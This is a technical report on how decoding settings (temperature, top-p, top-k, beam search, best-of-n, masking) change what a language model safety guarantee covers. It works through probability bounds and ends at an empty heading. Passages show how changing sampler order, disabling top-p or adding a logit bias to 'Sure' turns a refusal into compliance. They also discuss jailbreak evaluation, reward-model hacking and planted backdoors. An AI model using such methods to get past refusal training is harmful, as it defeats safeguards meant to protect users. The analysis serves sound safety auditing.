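# Decoding settings and the scope of language model guarantees

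## How a model's probabilities become text, and what a guarantee has to name

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one piece, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until the reply ends. The same model can produce quite different text under different decoding procedures.

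Users see only outputs, which come from the model and the decoding procedure together. This makes it unclear what developers and auditors would be guaranteeing if they said that a model will not, for instance, explain how to make a nerve agent. Perhaps the guarantee can hold for any decoding procedure, or perhaps it has to name the procedure and the number of times someone may run it.

### From tokens to probabilities

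The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically between ten thousand and a hundred thousand, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. For the text so far, the network computes one number per token, the token's logit. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

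P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential of a number is always positive, so every token gets a nonzero probability, even one that would be absurd as a continuation.

The probability of a whole output is the product of its steps (the product rule):

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₘ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₘ | w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)

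Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it.

Suppose a user sends a harmful request and the model's reply can open with only three tokens: "Sorry", with probability 0.989, "Unfortunately", with 0.010, and "Sure", with 0.001. (Logits of 6.90, 2.30 and 0 give these values to within rounding.) Suppose also that "Sure" always leads to a harmful answer and the other two always lead to a refusal. By the product rule, each harmful reply then has probability at most 0.001, and all the harmful replies together have probability exactly 0.001. Real models spread probability over thousands of openings, and a reply that begins with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal later.

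### The decoding rules

Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*, define a decoding algorithm as a procedure that takes an input and returns a sequence from the space of possible outputs. This broad definition suits questions about safety because it covers the whole procedure with all its settings, including any search or scoring that happens before the user sees the text.

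The simplest rule is plain sampling, which draws each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into one piece per token, where each piece's length is its token's probability. In the example, a dart that lands below 0.989 gives "Sorry", one between 0.989 and 0.999 gives "Unfortunately", and one in the last thousandth gives "Sure". No other rule's outputs follow the model's distribution exactly, so a statement about "the model's probabilities" is a statement about this particular decoding rule.

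At each step, greedy decoding takes the most probable token, arg max P(v). In the example it always returns "Sorry", so the probability that it returns "Sure" is 0.

Temperature, written T, is a number that divides every logit before the softmax:

P_T(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Applying a temperature T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1 the distribution sharpens, approaching greedy decoding as T approaches 0. Above 1 it flattens towards equal chances for all tokens. At T = 2 the square roots of the probabilities are 0.994, 0.100 and 0.032, which add up to 1.126, so "Sure" ends up with 0.032 / 1.126, or 2.8%. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, and "Sure" falls to about one in a million (0.0001%), but no temperature above zero brings it to exactly 0.

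Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the others, and rescales:

P_k(v) = P(v) / Σ P(u), with the sum over the k tokens that remain

Setting k = 2 removes the complying token, but k = 3 keeps it at its original 0.1%, because top-k filters tokens only by rank, however improbable they are.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, uses the probabilities to decide how many tokens to keep. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced the method, defines the nucleus as the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p. The method rescales the probabilities within that set, samples from it, and gives every other token probability 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts top-p with top-k using the prompt "2 + 2 =", where the token "4" has 99% of the probability. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only "4", while top-k at 50 also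 keeps 49 wrong answers. A firmly trained refusal similarly puts nearly all the probability on one token. In the example, "Sorry" alone fills the nucleus at p = 0.95, so the reply is always a refusal, and "Sure" gets in only when p is above 0.999.

As Aboulalaâ explains, developers usually truncate to keep implausible tokens out of replies. If about 3% of the probability at each step lies on such tokens, a 500-token reply will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. Developers did not introduce truncation for safety, so any protection it gives against rare harmful openings is a side effect.

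Beam search looks for a probable whole output instead of committing to one token at a time. It keeps a fixed number k of partial outputs. At each step it extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary, computes the probability of each extension by the product rule, and keeps the k most probable. At the end it returns the best finished output, often after dividing the log-probability by a power of the length to reduce the bias toward short outputs. Josifoski and colleagues illustrate the difference from greedy decoding with a fictional model that must give the shortest name of a US president. Greedy decoding returns "James" because "Ja" is the most probable first token, while beam search finds "John", which is more probable as a whole.

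The same thing could in principle happen with refusals. Suppose that the refusals in the example split over thousands of wordings, each with a probability of at most 0.0004, while "Sure" leads to one fixed text half of the time. That text then has probability 0.0005 and is the most probable single output, even though 99.9% of plain samples are refusals. A beam of three would almost certainly drop "Sure" at the second step, since several continuations of "Sorry" would outrank it. A beam of 2,000 would keep it, because fewer than 2,000 partial outputs can each have a probability above 0.0005. Few people run beams that wide, and Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search. Still, "refuses under greedy decoding" and "refuses under a search for the most probable reply" are separate claims.

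Best-of-n selection draws n whole outputs y₁, …, yₙ, scores each with a function s(yᵢ), and returns the one with the highest score. Its effect on safety depends almost entirely on the scoring function. If the scorer gives refusals the highest scores, the user gets a harmful reply only when all n draws are harmful, which has probability 0.001ⁿ at T = 1. If the scorer rewards apparent helpfulness and gives the "Sure" replies the highest scores, the user gets a harmful reply when even one draw is harmful.

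### Order of operations

Software for running models applies several of these steps in sequence. *Concept Deep Dive*, a documentation page from the AI company Mistral, notes that users can combine samplers and that the order of the samplers affects the final distribution. Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p, but not all software follows it.

vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, starts with a mask of allowed tokens, then applies adjustments to individual logits and penalties for repetition, then temperature, then min-p (a cutoff relative to the most probable token), then top-k and top-p, and finally makes the draw. llama.cpp, another open-source program, which many people use to run models on their own machines, goes the other way round. The manual page for Debian's *llama-server* lists its default order, with top-k and top-p near the middle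 and temperature at the very end. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) also defines top-p in this way, with the nucleus chosen first from the model's own probabilities and the temperature applied inside it.

The order in which temperature and the nucleus cutoff are applied can decide whether a failure is possible at all. Suppose T = 2 and p = 0.98 in the example, with other cutoffs off. vLLM applies the temperature first, which flattens the distribution to 88.3%, 8.9% and 2.8%. The two refusals together reach only 97.2%, so the nucleus also includes "Sure", which keeps its 2.8%. llama.cpp applies the nucleus first. "Sorry" fills it with 98.9%, so "Sure" is removed before the temperature is applied and has probability 0. The same weights, prompt, T and p can therefore describe a system that never complies or one that complies about once in 36 tries.

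### Many draws

All of this concerns a single output. If p now stands for the per-draw failure probability, a single draw avoids failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure in n draws is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For small values this is close to n × p. The table gives the example's figures, with the temperature rows using no truncation.

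| Decoding rule | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" | At least one "Sure" in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95, T = 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | about 0.01% |
| T = 1 (plain sampling) | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| T = 2 | 88.3% | 8.9% | 2.8% | 94% |

Reaching a 50% chance of at least one harmful reply takes about 25 draws at T = 2, 693 at T = 1, and about 680,000 at T = 0.5.

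The formula assumes independent attempts, with the same prompt each time, a fresh random number for each token, and no memory of earlier attempts. If a server reuses its random seed, it returns the same reply each time, so a hundred requests amount to one draw. If a user rewrites the prompt after each refusal, the attempts no longer share the same prompt, and p may well rise from one to the next.

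### The parts of a guarantee

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) reduces a safety question about jailbreaks (outputs that get past a model's safety training) to a model, a decoding strategy, a prompt, a judge and a likelihood threshold. A complete guarantee would also include the number of draws, and might read: "For these weights, for every prompt in this set, under this decoding rule, the probability that this judge marks at least one of n independent outputs as a failure is at most ε."

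Each part can go wrong if the author of the guarantee leaves it vague.

- The weights are one exact set of parameters. A fine-tuned copy is a different model.
- The prompts may be a list, or a distribution from which users' prompts supposedly come. An average failure rate of 0.1% over a distribution is compatible with some prompt that fails half of the time. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, keep the two levels apart by reporting what share of inputs satisfies a requirement with at least a given probability.
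- The decoding rule includes the order of its steps, as the case of T = 2 and p = 0.98 makes plain.
- The number of draws n is easy to forget, because a claim without it looks complete. It usually means n = 1.
- The judge is the classifier, model or person that decides what counts as a failure. If the judge misses a kind of harm, the guarantee does not cover that kind.
- The bound ε needs a statement of what it bounds.

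Lin and colleagues formulate this last point differently. They ask whether there is a single response that the judge counts as a jailbreak and whose probability reaches the threshold. Because any single long text is improbable, they scale the threshold to the typical probability of an output of that length. This is a sensible way to set up a search, but finding no such response does not limit the total probability of a jailbreak. A thousand harmful responses with a probability of 0.00001 each add up to 1%, yet none of them would reach a threshold of 0.0001.

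### "Never" and "with probability at most ε"

A guarantee that something never happens is a claim about the support of the decoding rule, the set of outputs that the rule can produce with probability above zero. If a harmful output lies outside the support, its probability stays 0 however many draws are taken. But a guarantee that the probability is at most ε per draw weakens as the number of draws grows. To keep the chance of any failure over a million draws below 1%, the per-draw probability must be about one in a hundred million.

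The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so sampling at any temperature above zero can produce any possible text. Training can make ε very small, but only the decoding rule can make it zero, through greedy choice, truncation or a mask.

The two kinds of claim also call for different evidence. Under greedy decoding a prompt has a single output, so one run is enough to check that prompt. Sampling allows many outputs, and Lin and colleagues calculate that top-k sampling with k = 10 allows 10²⁰ different replies of 20 tokens. Finding a harmful reply proves that it is possible, but a search that finds none covers only the replies it searched. The same limit applies to the method of Spieker and colleagues, which follows the more probable branches of a model's output tree and leaves out the probability of the branches it cuts off. If the property describes a violation, a result above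 zero proves that the violation can happen, but a result of zero doesn't rule it out, because the violation might be in a cut branch. The method can still give an upper bound by counting all the cut probability as violations.

### Three answers

One answer to the central question is that a guarantee should hold for every decoding rule, because whoever holds the weights picks the rule. Many developers publish their weights, and the person who downloads them also runs the decoding software. Debian's manual page lists temperature, top-k, top-p and the order of the steps as command-line options. The default top-p is 0.95, under which the example never yields "Sure", but one option turns top-p off. Another option adds a chosen number to the logit of a chosen token. Adding 7 to the logit of "Sure" multiplies its odds by about 1,100, which makes it more probable than "Sorry", so even greedy decoding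 returns the harmful reply. A guarantee that fails when someone changes one command-line option seems to establish little, if anything, about the weights.

No model can guarantee harmless output under literally every decoding rule, because a rule that ignores the logits and prints a fixed harmful text is also a decoding rule. Anyone who wants such a guarantee has to narrow it. They can restrict it to rules that stay within some distance of the model's own probabilities, so that a bound for one rule also limits the others. Or they can make a claim about what the weights contain. If a model has never learned a synthesis route, for example, changing the temperature will not bring it out, except by chance, as random typing could.

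Another answer is that a guarantee should hold for a named rule, because people use the deployed system and any harm would come from it. As Spieker and colleagues put it, "A deployed model must commit to a decoding rule." A failure probability also has no definite value until someone fixes the rule; in the example, it ranges from 0 to 2.8% per draw. Formal methods need the rule for the same reason. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a program for computing bounds on a model's output probabilities, explains that these bounds apply to the distribution after temperature and truncation, and that the decoding strategy must stay the same throughout generation. However, Spieker and colleagues point out that their proof works unchanged at any fixed temperature, so an auditor can repeat the calculation for several settings and publish an operating envelope, the range of settings over which the guarantee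 has support.

The decoding rule that a guarantee names has to be the one in use. Lin and colleagues complain that most jailbreak evaluations use only greedy decoding, while deployed systems sample. Spieker and colleagues studied a small model that plans manufacturing steps, and found that a version with 100% accuracy on its test set still put over 9% of its probability on plans that greedy decoding never selects. Those plans aren't necessarily bad, but a greedy test doesn't check them.

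The remaining option is to have the decoding rule enforce the guarantee. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the basic technique, constrained decoding, which at each step limits the vocabulary to tokens that keep the output valid under a stated grammar. vLLM does this masking before anything else, by setting the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so these tokens have probability 0, and no later step can change that. Dividing by a temperature or adding 7 leaves the logit at minus infinity, truncation only removes tokens, and greedy choice comes after the mask. With "Sure" masked, the probability of drawing it in the example is 0 at every temperature and for any number of draws. The proof does not depend on the weights, which is a large advantage because the weights are not well understood.

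Masking tokens works for properties that a program can check one token at a time, such as whether an output is well-formed JSON (a standard data format). Harmfulness is not obviously such a property. Masking "Sure" does not prevent a reply that opens with "Certainly", and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the mask.

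## Proofs: when a bound under one decoding rule carries over to another

The softmax never gives a token probability zero, so a developer can't truthfully promise "never" under plain sampling. (Computers round, and a tiny enough probability can become an exact zero, but nobody should rest a safety claim on that.)

A developer can still promise that failures are rare under plain sampling, but many users run the model under some other rule. Suppose failures have probability at most one in a million under plain sampling. Top-p at 0.9, a temperature of 2 or best-of-16 selection might raise that probability. For some rules there is a proven, useful bound on the new probability, while for others the worst case is certain failure. Derivations without a cited paper are this report's own, worked from the definitions.

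### The amplification factor

Let P(y) be the probability of a whole output y under one decoding rule and Q(y) its probability under another, for the same weights and prompt. The amplification factor from P to Q is the largest ratio between them over all the outputs that Q can produce:

M = max Q(y) / P(y)

If Q can produce an output that P cannot, M is infinite.

Now let E be the set of outputs that count as failures, and suppose that P(E) ≤ ε. Every output in E satisfies Q(y) ≤ M × P(y). Adding up these inequalities over E gives

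Q(E) ≤ M × P(E) ≤ M × ε

The proof doesn't depend on what E contains, so the same M works for every definition of failure.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak published this bound in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), where they compare a model with a "safe" model that never saw a particular copyrighted work. They call the two models k bits apart if no output is more than 2^k times as likely under the first as under the second, and the same limit then applies to every event. The argument holds for any two probability distributions, so it also covers one set of weights under two decoding rules.

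Copyright bounds can tolerate a much larger factor than safety bounds. A model that never saw a long text will reproduce it by accident with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the text's length, so the probability stays tiny even when multiplied by about a million (k = 20). In safety, multiplying a one-in-a-million failure bound by a million gives a bound of about 1, which no longer limits the failure probability.

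The factor also depends on direction. Going from plain sampling to nucleus sampling, M is finite, but going from nucleus sampling back to plain sampling it is infinite, because plain sampling can produce everything that the cutoff removed. Nucleus sampling never lowers the probability of an output that survives, so the strongest general statement in that direction is

P(E) ≤ Q(E) + P(outputs that Q excludes)

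With p = 0.9 and 100 tokens, the outputs that top-p excludes can hold up to 1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997%, of the probability under plain sampling. A model that never fails under top-p at 0.9 could therefore fail almost every time under plain sampling.

The usual substitute for the maximum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the mean of log(Q(y)/P(y)) over outputs drawn from Q, because an average is easier to estimate. Vyas and colleagues prove a version of their lemma for the KL divergence, but it requires the log-ratio to stay close to its mean and adds a term for the probability that it does not. For rare failures, this term can matter more than the rest of the bound. Suppose a failure has probability 0.000001 under P and 0.01 under Q, and the other outputs keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence is then only about 0.12 bits, even though failures are ten thousand times as likely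 under Q.

### Truncation

The tokens in a nucleus hold at least p of the probability between them, so rescaling can raise no token by more than a factor of 1/p. For an output of m tokens this gives

M ≤ (1/p)^m

The table starts from a failure bound of one in a million under plain sampling.

| Top-p setting | Largest factor over 100 tokens | Failure bound over 100 tokens | Length at which the bound reaches 100% |
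|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 37,600 | 3.8% | 132 tokens |
| 0.95 | 169 | 0.017% | 270 tokens |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 0.0003% | 1,375 tokens |

A tighter proof would not remove the factor. Suppose the most probable token has probability exactly 0.9 at each of 100 steps. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 then keeps only that token at every step, so it always returns the same text, even if that text is harmful. Plain sampling returns that text about once in 37,600 attempts.

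Two refinements make the number smaller in practice. The first is to have the server log S, the share of probability that the cutoff keeps at each step. The exact factor for a particular output is the product of 1/S over its steps. When the model is confident, one token often holds 99% or more of the probability, so that step contributes a factor close to 1.

The second refinement applies when the first d tokens determine whether a reply is a failure. The proof then applies to those d tokens alone, so the factor is at most (1/p)^d regardless of the reply's length. With p = 0.9 and d = 10, that is 2.9 instead of 37,600. This helps when a model's refusal or compliance is clear from the opening, but much less when a reply turns harmful halfway through.

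Top-k sampling has no comparable bound. The k most probable tokens could hold as little as k/V of the probability, where V is the vocabulary size. With k = 50 and V = 100,000, one step can multiply a token's probability by 2,000 and two steps can multiply it by four million, which makes a one-in-a-million bound vacuous. Real distributions are rarely so flat, and an auditor can measure how much probability the top 50 tokens hold. But that measurement covers only the tested prompts, whereas the nucleus bound of 1/p holds for every prompt by construction.

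Nucleus sampling also guarantees that tokens below a certain probability are never sampled, which plain sampling does not. The tokens ranked ahead of the last one to enter the nucleus total less than p, so that last token and everything below it hold more than 1 − p between them. It is the most probable of that group, which has at most V members, so its probability exceeds (1 − p)/V. With p = 0.9 and V = 100,000, any token with probability below one in a million is certain to be outside the nucleus. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) similarly notes that a general language model's output probabilities can be arbitrarily small, which undermines one of the paper's statistical estimates, and that nucleus sampling restores a limit.

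Rescaling at each token also changes the relative probabilities of two outputs that both survive the cutoffs, because each is divided by its own sequence of S values. A harmful text that passes through many uncertain steps gains probability relative to a refusal that passes through few. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that, after rescaling at each step, a text with a higher score does not necessarily get a higher probability.

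Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, built versions of top-k and top-p that rescale only once, over complete outputs, so that surviving outputs keep their relative probabilities. These versions need an approximate sampler that proposes whole texts and accepts or rejects them. On the Pythia family of models, they performed worse than the ordinary versions in most configurations. Gareev and colleagues conclude that distorting the relative probabilities is an important feature of ordinary truncation, so developers have little reason to give it up for a simpler proof.

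### Temperatures above 1

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the probability of a whole output under temperature in a convenient form. In the notation used here,

P_T(y) = P(y)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₘ)

where Zₜ is the sum, over all tokens v, of P(v)^(1/T) at step t. When T is above 1, the exponent 1/T is below 1, and raising a number between 0 and 1 to such a power never makes it smaller. The probabilities at a step add up to 1, so their powers add up to at least 1. Every Z is therefore at least 1, and dropping them all gives

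P_T(y) ≤ P(y)^(1/T)

This formula gives a useful limit on the probability of one specific text. If a model outputs a particular password from its training data with probability 10⁻¹² at T = 1, it does so with probability at most 10⁻⁶ at T = 2. In the earlier example, the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.1% to 2.8% at T = 2, below the formula's limit of 3.2%.

Most failures are not one specific text, though. For a set E, the sum of the powers is largest when all its members are equally likely, which gives

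P_T(E) ≤ |E|^(1−1/T) × P(E)^(1/T)

Here |E| is the number of outputs in the set. Suppose a refusal token has 99.9% of the probability and 100,000 bad tokens have 10⁻⁸ each, for a total of 0.1% at T = 1. At T = 2, each bad token's weight becomes the square root of 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻⁴, so together they weigh 10, against about 1 for the refusal, and the model fails 91% of the time. The formula gives a bound of 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

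The formula gives a value below 1 only when |E|^(T−1) is smaller than 1/P(E). For a one-in-a-million failure rate at T = 2, the set of failures would have to contain fewer than a million outputs, and a harmful answer of any substantial length has far more wordings than that. The bound is much tighter for small increases in temperature. At T = 1.1, a set of 10²⁰ harmful texts with a total probability of one in a million rises to at most 0.023%. A developer who wants to allow a range of temperatures could therefore prove something useful for T = 1.1, if someone can bound the number of harmful texts, but almost nothing for T = 2.

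### Temperatures below 1 and greedy decoding

Lowering the temperature is the cautious choice if the failures are improbable compared with the alternatives. But a failure can be the most probable single token even when most of the probability is on safe ones, and then lowering the temperature makes it more likely. For example, a model might refuse in many different ways and comply in only one, with probability 0.30 on the harmful token and 0.10 on each of seven refusal openings.

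| Decoding rule | Probability of the harmful token |
|---|---|
| T = 2 | 20% |
| T = 1 | 30% |
| T = 0.5 | 56% |
| Greedy | 100% |

Differentiating the temperature formula shows that a small reduction in temperature raises a token's probability exactly when its log-probability is above the average log-probability, with each token weighted by its current probability. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the model and the prompt, so an auditor cannot assume it.

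Sampling at a temperature T below 1 can increase a token's probability by a factor of at most 1/p_max, where p_max is the probability of the most likely token at that step. This holds because the normalizer Z at that step is at least p_max^(1/T). If p_max is at least 0.9 at every step, the overall bound is (1/0.9)^m, the same as for nucleus sampling. If p_max is 0.05 at some step, that step alone can contribute a factor of 20.

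Greedy decoding is the limit of this process. It always returns the same output for a given prompt, so its amplification factor is 1 divided by that output's probability under plain sampling. For a 200-token reply whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.9, that probability is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even with a proof that plain sampling fails at most once in a million draws, this reply could be harmful, and greedy decoding would return it every time.

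A bound for greedy decoding doesn't carry over to plain sampling either. If the greedy output is safe and has probability g, we can conclude only that plain sampling fails with probability at most 1 − g. For the 200-token reply, this bound is practically 100%.

Bounds carry over more easily when outputs are short. If the sampling bound ε is smaller than g, the probability of sampling the greedy output, then the greedy output must be safe, because a harmful output with probability g would violate the bound by itself. An auditor can compute g by running the model once with greedy decoding and multiplying the token probabilities. For a 200-token reply and a bound of one in a million, g exceeds the bound only if the token probabilities have a geometric mean above about 93%. For a one-word reply with probability 0.99, any sampling bound below 99% implies that the greedy output is safe, and a safe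 greedy output limits the probability of a harmful sample to 1%.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, as in the example of "James" and "John", and Josifoski and colleagues add that there is no limit to how far short of the maximum probability its output can fall. Beam search output, which is sometimes an empty reply, therefore needs its own factor of 1/P(y).

Lowering the temperature does not move a model towards its most probable complete replies. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) contrasts this with power sampling, which does so by raising the probability of each complete output to a power α and rescaling once. Compared with low temperature, power sampling gives more weight to tokens with a few very likely continuations and less to tokens with many unlikely ones. Low temperature rescales at every token, each time by a constant Z. According to *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling*,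 the two methods agree only if the product of these Z values is the same for every output, which it generally is not.

Low-temperature sampling and power sampling can have opposite effects on safety. Suppose that "Sorry" has probability 0.7 and leads to ten equally likely wordings, while "Sure" has probability 0.3 and always leads to the same harmful text. At T = 0.5, the probability of the harmful text falls from 30% to 16%. Under power sampling with α = 2, the matching exponent, it rises to 65%, because each refusal wording starts with a probability of only 0.07. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports a smaller gap in its own two-token example, where the share of answers that begin with an uncertain token is 0.308 at T = 0.5 and 0.213 under power sampling.

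*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes Power-SMC, an algorithm that approximates power sampling in practice by running many partial outputs in parallel. A guarantee that covers "temperatures down to 0.5" would not cover a server that runs Power-SMC at α = 2.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection can return a failure only if at least one of its n draws is a failure. If each draw fails with probability ε under plain sampling, then whatever the scoring function does,

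Q(E) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ n × ε

The first inequality becomes an equality when the scorer ranks every failure above every acceptable output. Other scorers give a lower failure probability, down to εⁿ for one that ranks every failure last.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, provide the exact formula behind these cases. Assume that no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y when the highest of the n scores lands exactly on y, so

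Q(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

The difference between F(y) and F⁻(y) is P(y). Since aⁿ − bⁿ is at most n × (a − b) when a and b lie between 0 and 1, no output can become more than n times as likely, so the amplification factor M is at most n regardless of the output's length. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound that implies the same result. It limits a family of divergences between best-of-n output and the base model. At the extreme of the family, the divergence is log M and the limit is log n.

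A factor of n is small compared with the worst case for truncation. Best-of-16 raises a probability of one in a million to at most 16 in a million, while top-p at 0.9 can raise it far more over 100 tokens. Many systems combine the methods, and the factors then multiply. If the 16 candidates come from nucleus sampling, the worst-case factor is 16 × (1/p)^m. The factors also multiply across requests. A service that draws 16 candidates for each of 1,000 requests makes 16,000 draws, though its users see only 1,000 replies.

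Developers more often report the KL divergence between best-of-n output and the base model. For years papers gave it as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper limit and can be far too high. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 with natural logarithms), however large n is. The formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and keeps growing. It is accurate when all outputs are so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat, which is typical of long replies. Beirami and colleagues use the divergence to judge how much of the base model's ability remains after selection. Because it is an average, developers can't tell from it whether the failures are the outputs whose probability rose by the full factor of n.

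### Scorers that reward bad outputs

The nε bound is an upper limit, and how close a system comes to it depends on the scorer. In practice the scorer is usually a reward model, a neural network that developers train to predict human ratings. Reward models score some outputs too high, and selecting the highest-scoring output favors these. As n grows, the selected output is more likely to be one of them.

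*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. The bound depends on the reward model's error, ε²_RM, which is the mean squared difference between its score and the true quality over outputs drawn from the base model. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample tends to include better outputs. The second is √(n × ε²_RM), which grows with n. The paper also constructs cases in which the shortfall grows at about the rate of the second term, so that term is not an artefact of the proof.

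This is because an average over typical outputs is barely affected by mistakes on rare ones. Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1, and the reward model is perfect except that it gives the top score to a kind of harmful reply that appears once in 10,000 draws and has a true quality of 0. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001. The user gets the harmful reply 0.01% of the time at n = 1, about 1% at n = 100, and about 63% at n = 10,000. A reward model with good average accuracy can therefore still produce the worst case that the selection bound allows.

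Theorem 1 of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, as n increases, true quality under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline steadily. The paper calls the turning point from improvement to decline the hacking threshold. If the theorem held without exceptions, an auditor who saw failures fall and then start to rise with n would know that they never fall again.

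However, Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative measure of true quality, and this seems too broad. Suppose that failures are exactly the outputs between the 80th and 90th percentiles of the reward model's scores, together with those between the 99.8th and 99.9th. The exact formula for best-of-n then gives a failure rate of

0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.998ⁿ

This is 10% at n = 1, 28% at n = 7, 5% at n = 50, 25% at n = 700 and under 1% at n = 5,000, so the curve turns three times. The setup satisfies the theorem's conditions on the sampling method. The one-turn result holds when true quality turns at most once as the score rises, for instance when outputs improve with the score up to a point and then get worse. Khalaf and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this condition, but a guarantee that extrapolates from small n to large n should have evidence that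 the condition holds.

In one of these experiments they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality for the top few percent. True quality rose with n and then fell, as they expected. Even when they reversed the relation for only the top 5%, a softer selection rule gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n, from about n = 50 onwards. Their method for choosing the setting needs a sample of true quality scores for calibration, which for safety would have to come from a trusted judge, at least for a while.

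Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an existing reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from n = 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7% at the same n.

As a remedy, Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score of any response that looks unlike the model's usual ones. On BigBench-Hard, results with the penalised score still fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0%. The penalty alone, without the reward score, did best, declining only from 22.9% to 22.1%. These failures are wrong answers, and the study did not test harmful replies, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject. A safety scorer that was not trained on some rare kind of harmful text could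 misjudge it in the same way, and selection over hundreds of candidates would turn up exactly that kind of text.

Huang and colleagues propose a different repair that limits the amplification factor. Their algorithm accepts each draw with a probability that depends on its reward score, and a setting β limits how far the output can drift from the base model. No output can become more than roughly R/β times as likely, where R is the highest possible reward. This limit stays fixed once β is chosen, whereas the worst-case factor under best-of-n is n, which grows with the amount of computation.

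### Decoding rules with a limit built in

That suggests designing the decoding rule to limit the factor, instead of calculating the factor afterwards. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) does this for copyright. It combines a capable model that may have memorised protected text with a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text, and keeps the total divergence from the safe model below a budget K over the whole output. This budget does not grow with the length of the output, as the allowance under nucleus sampling does. However, the divergence is mainly KL, which is an average, so the guarantee can still allow a rare output to become much more likely.

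*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) avoids that weakness by controlling every output separately. Its rule uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, though it is not known which. In each round, the rule draws a candidate from a randomly chosen model and computes the candidate's probability under all k models. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k. If it accepts no candidate in R rounds, it gives no answer.

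A single round returns a given output with probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it. That can't exceed the output's average probability under any s of the models, including the s safest. Summing over the unsafe outputs and R rounds gives a risk of at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. As with M, this holds for every definition of "unsafe". If the s safest models each produce an unsafe output with probability one in a million and R = 10, the combined system does so with probability at most one in 100,000, even if an attacker built the other models.

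The tradeoff is that the rule sometimes returns no answer. If one round accepts with probability 0.1, ten rounds end without an answer 35% of the time, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even benign language models can overlap very little. The rule also gives no protection on a prompt where all the models fail. They note that some jailbreaks work on many models at once, so they expect the method to be more useful against hidden backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in more than k − s of the models. The bound applies to one call, so the risk adds up over repeated calls, as it does elsewhere.

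### What the model entails and what the decoder produces

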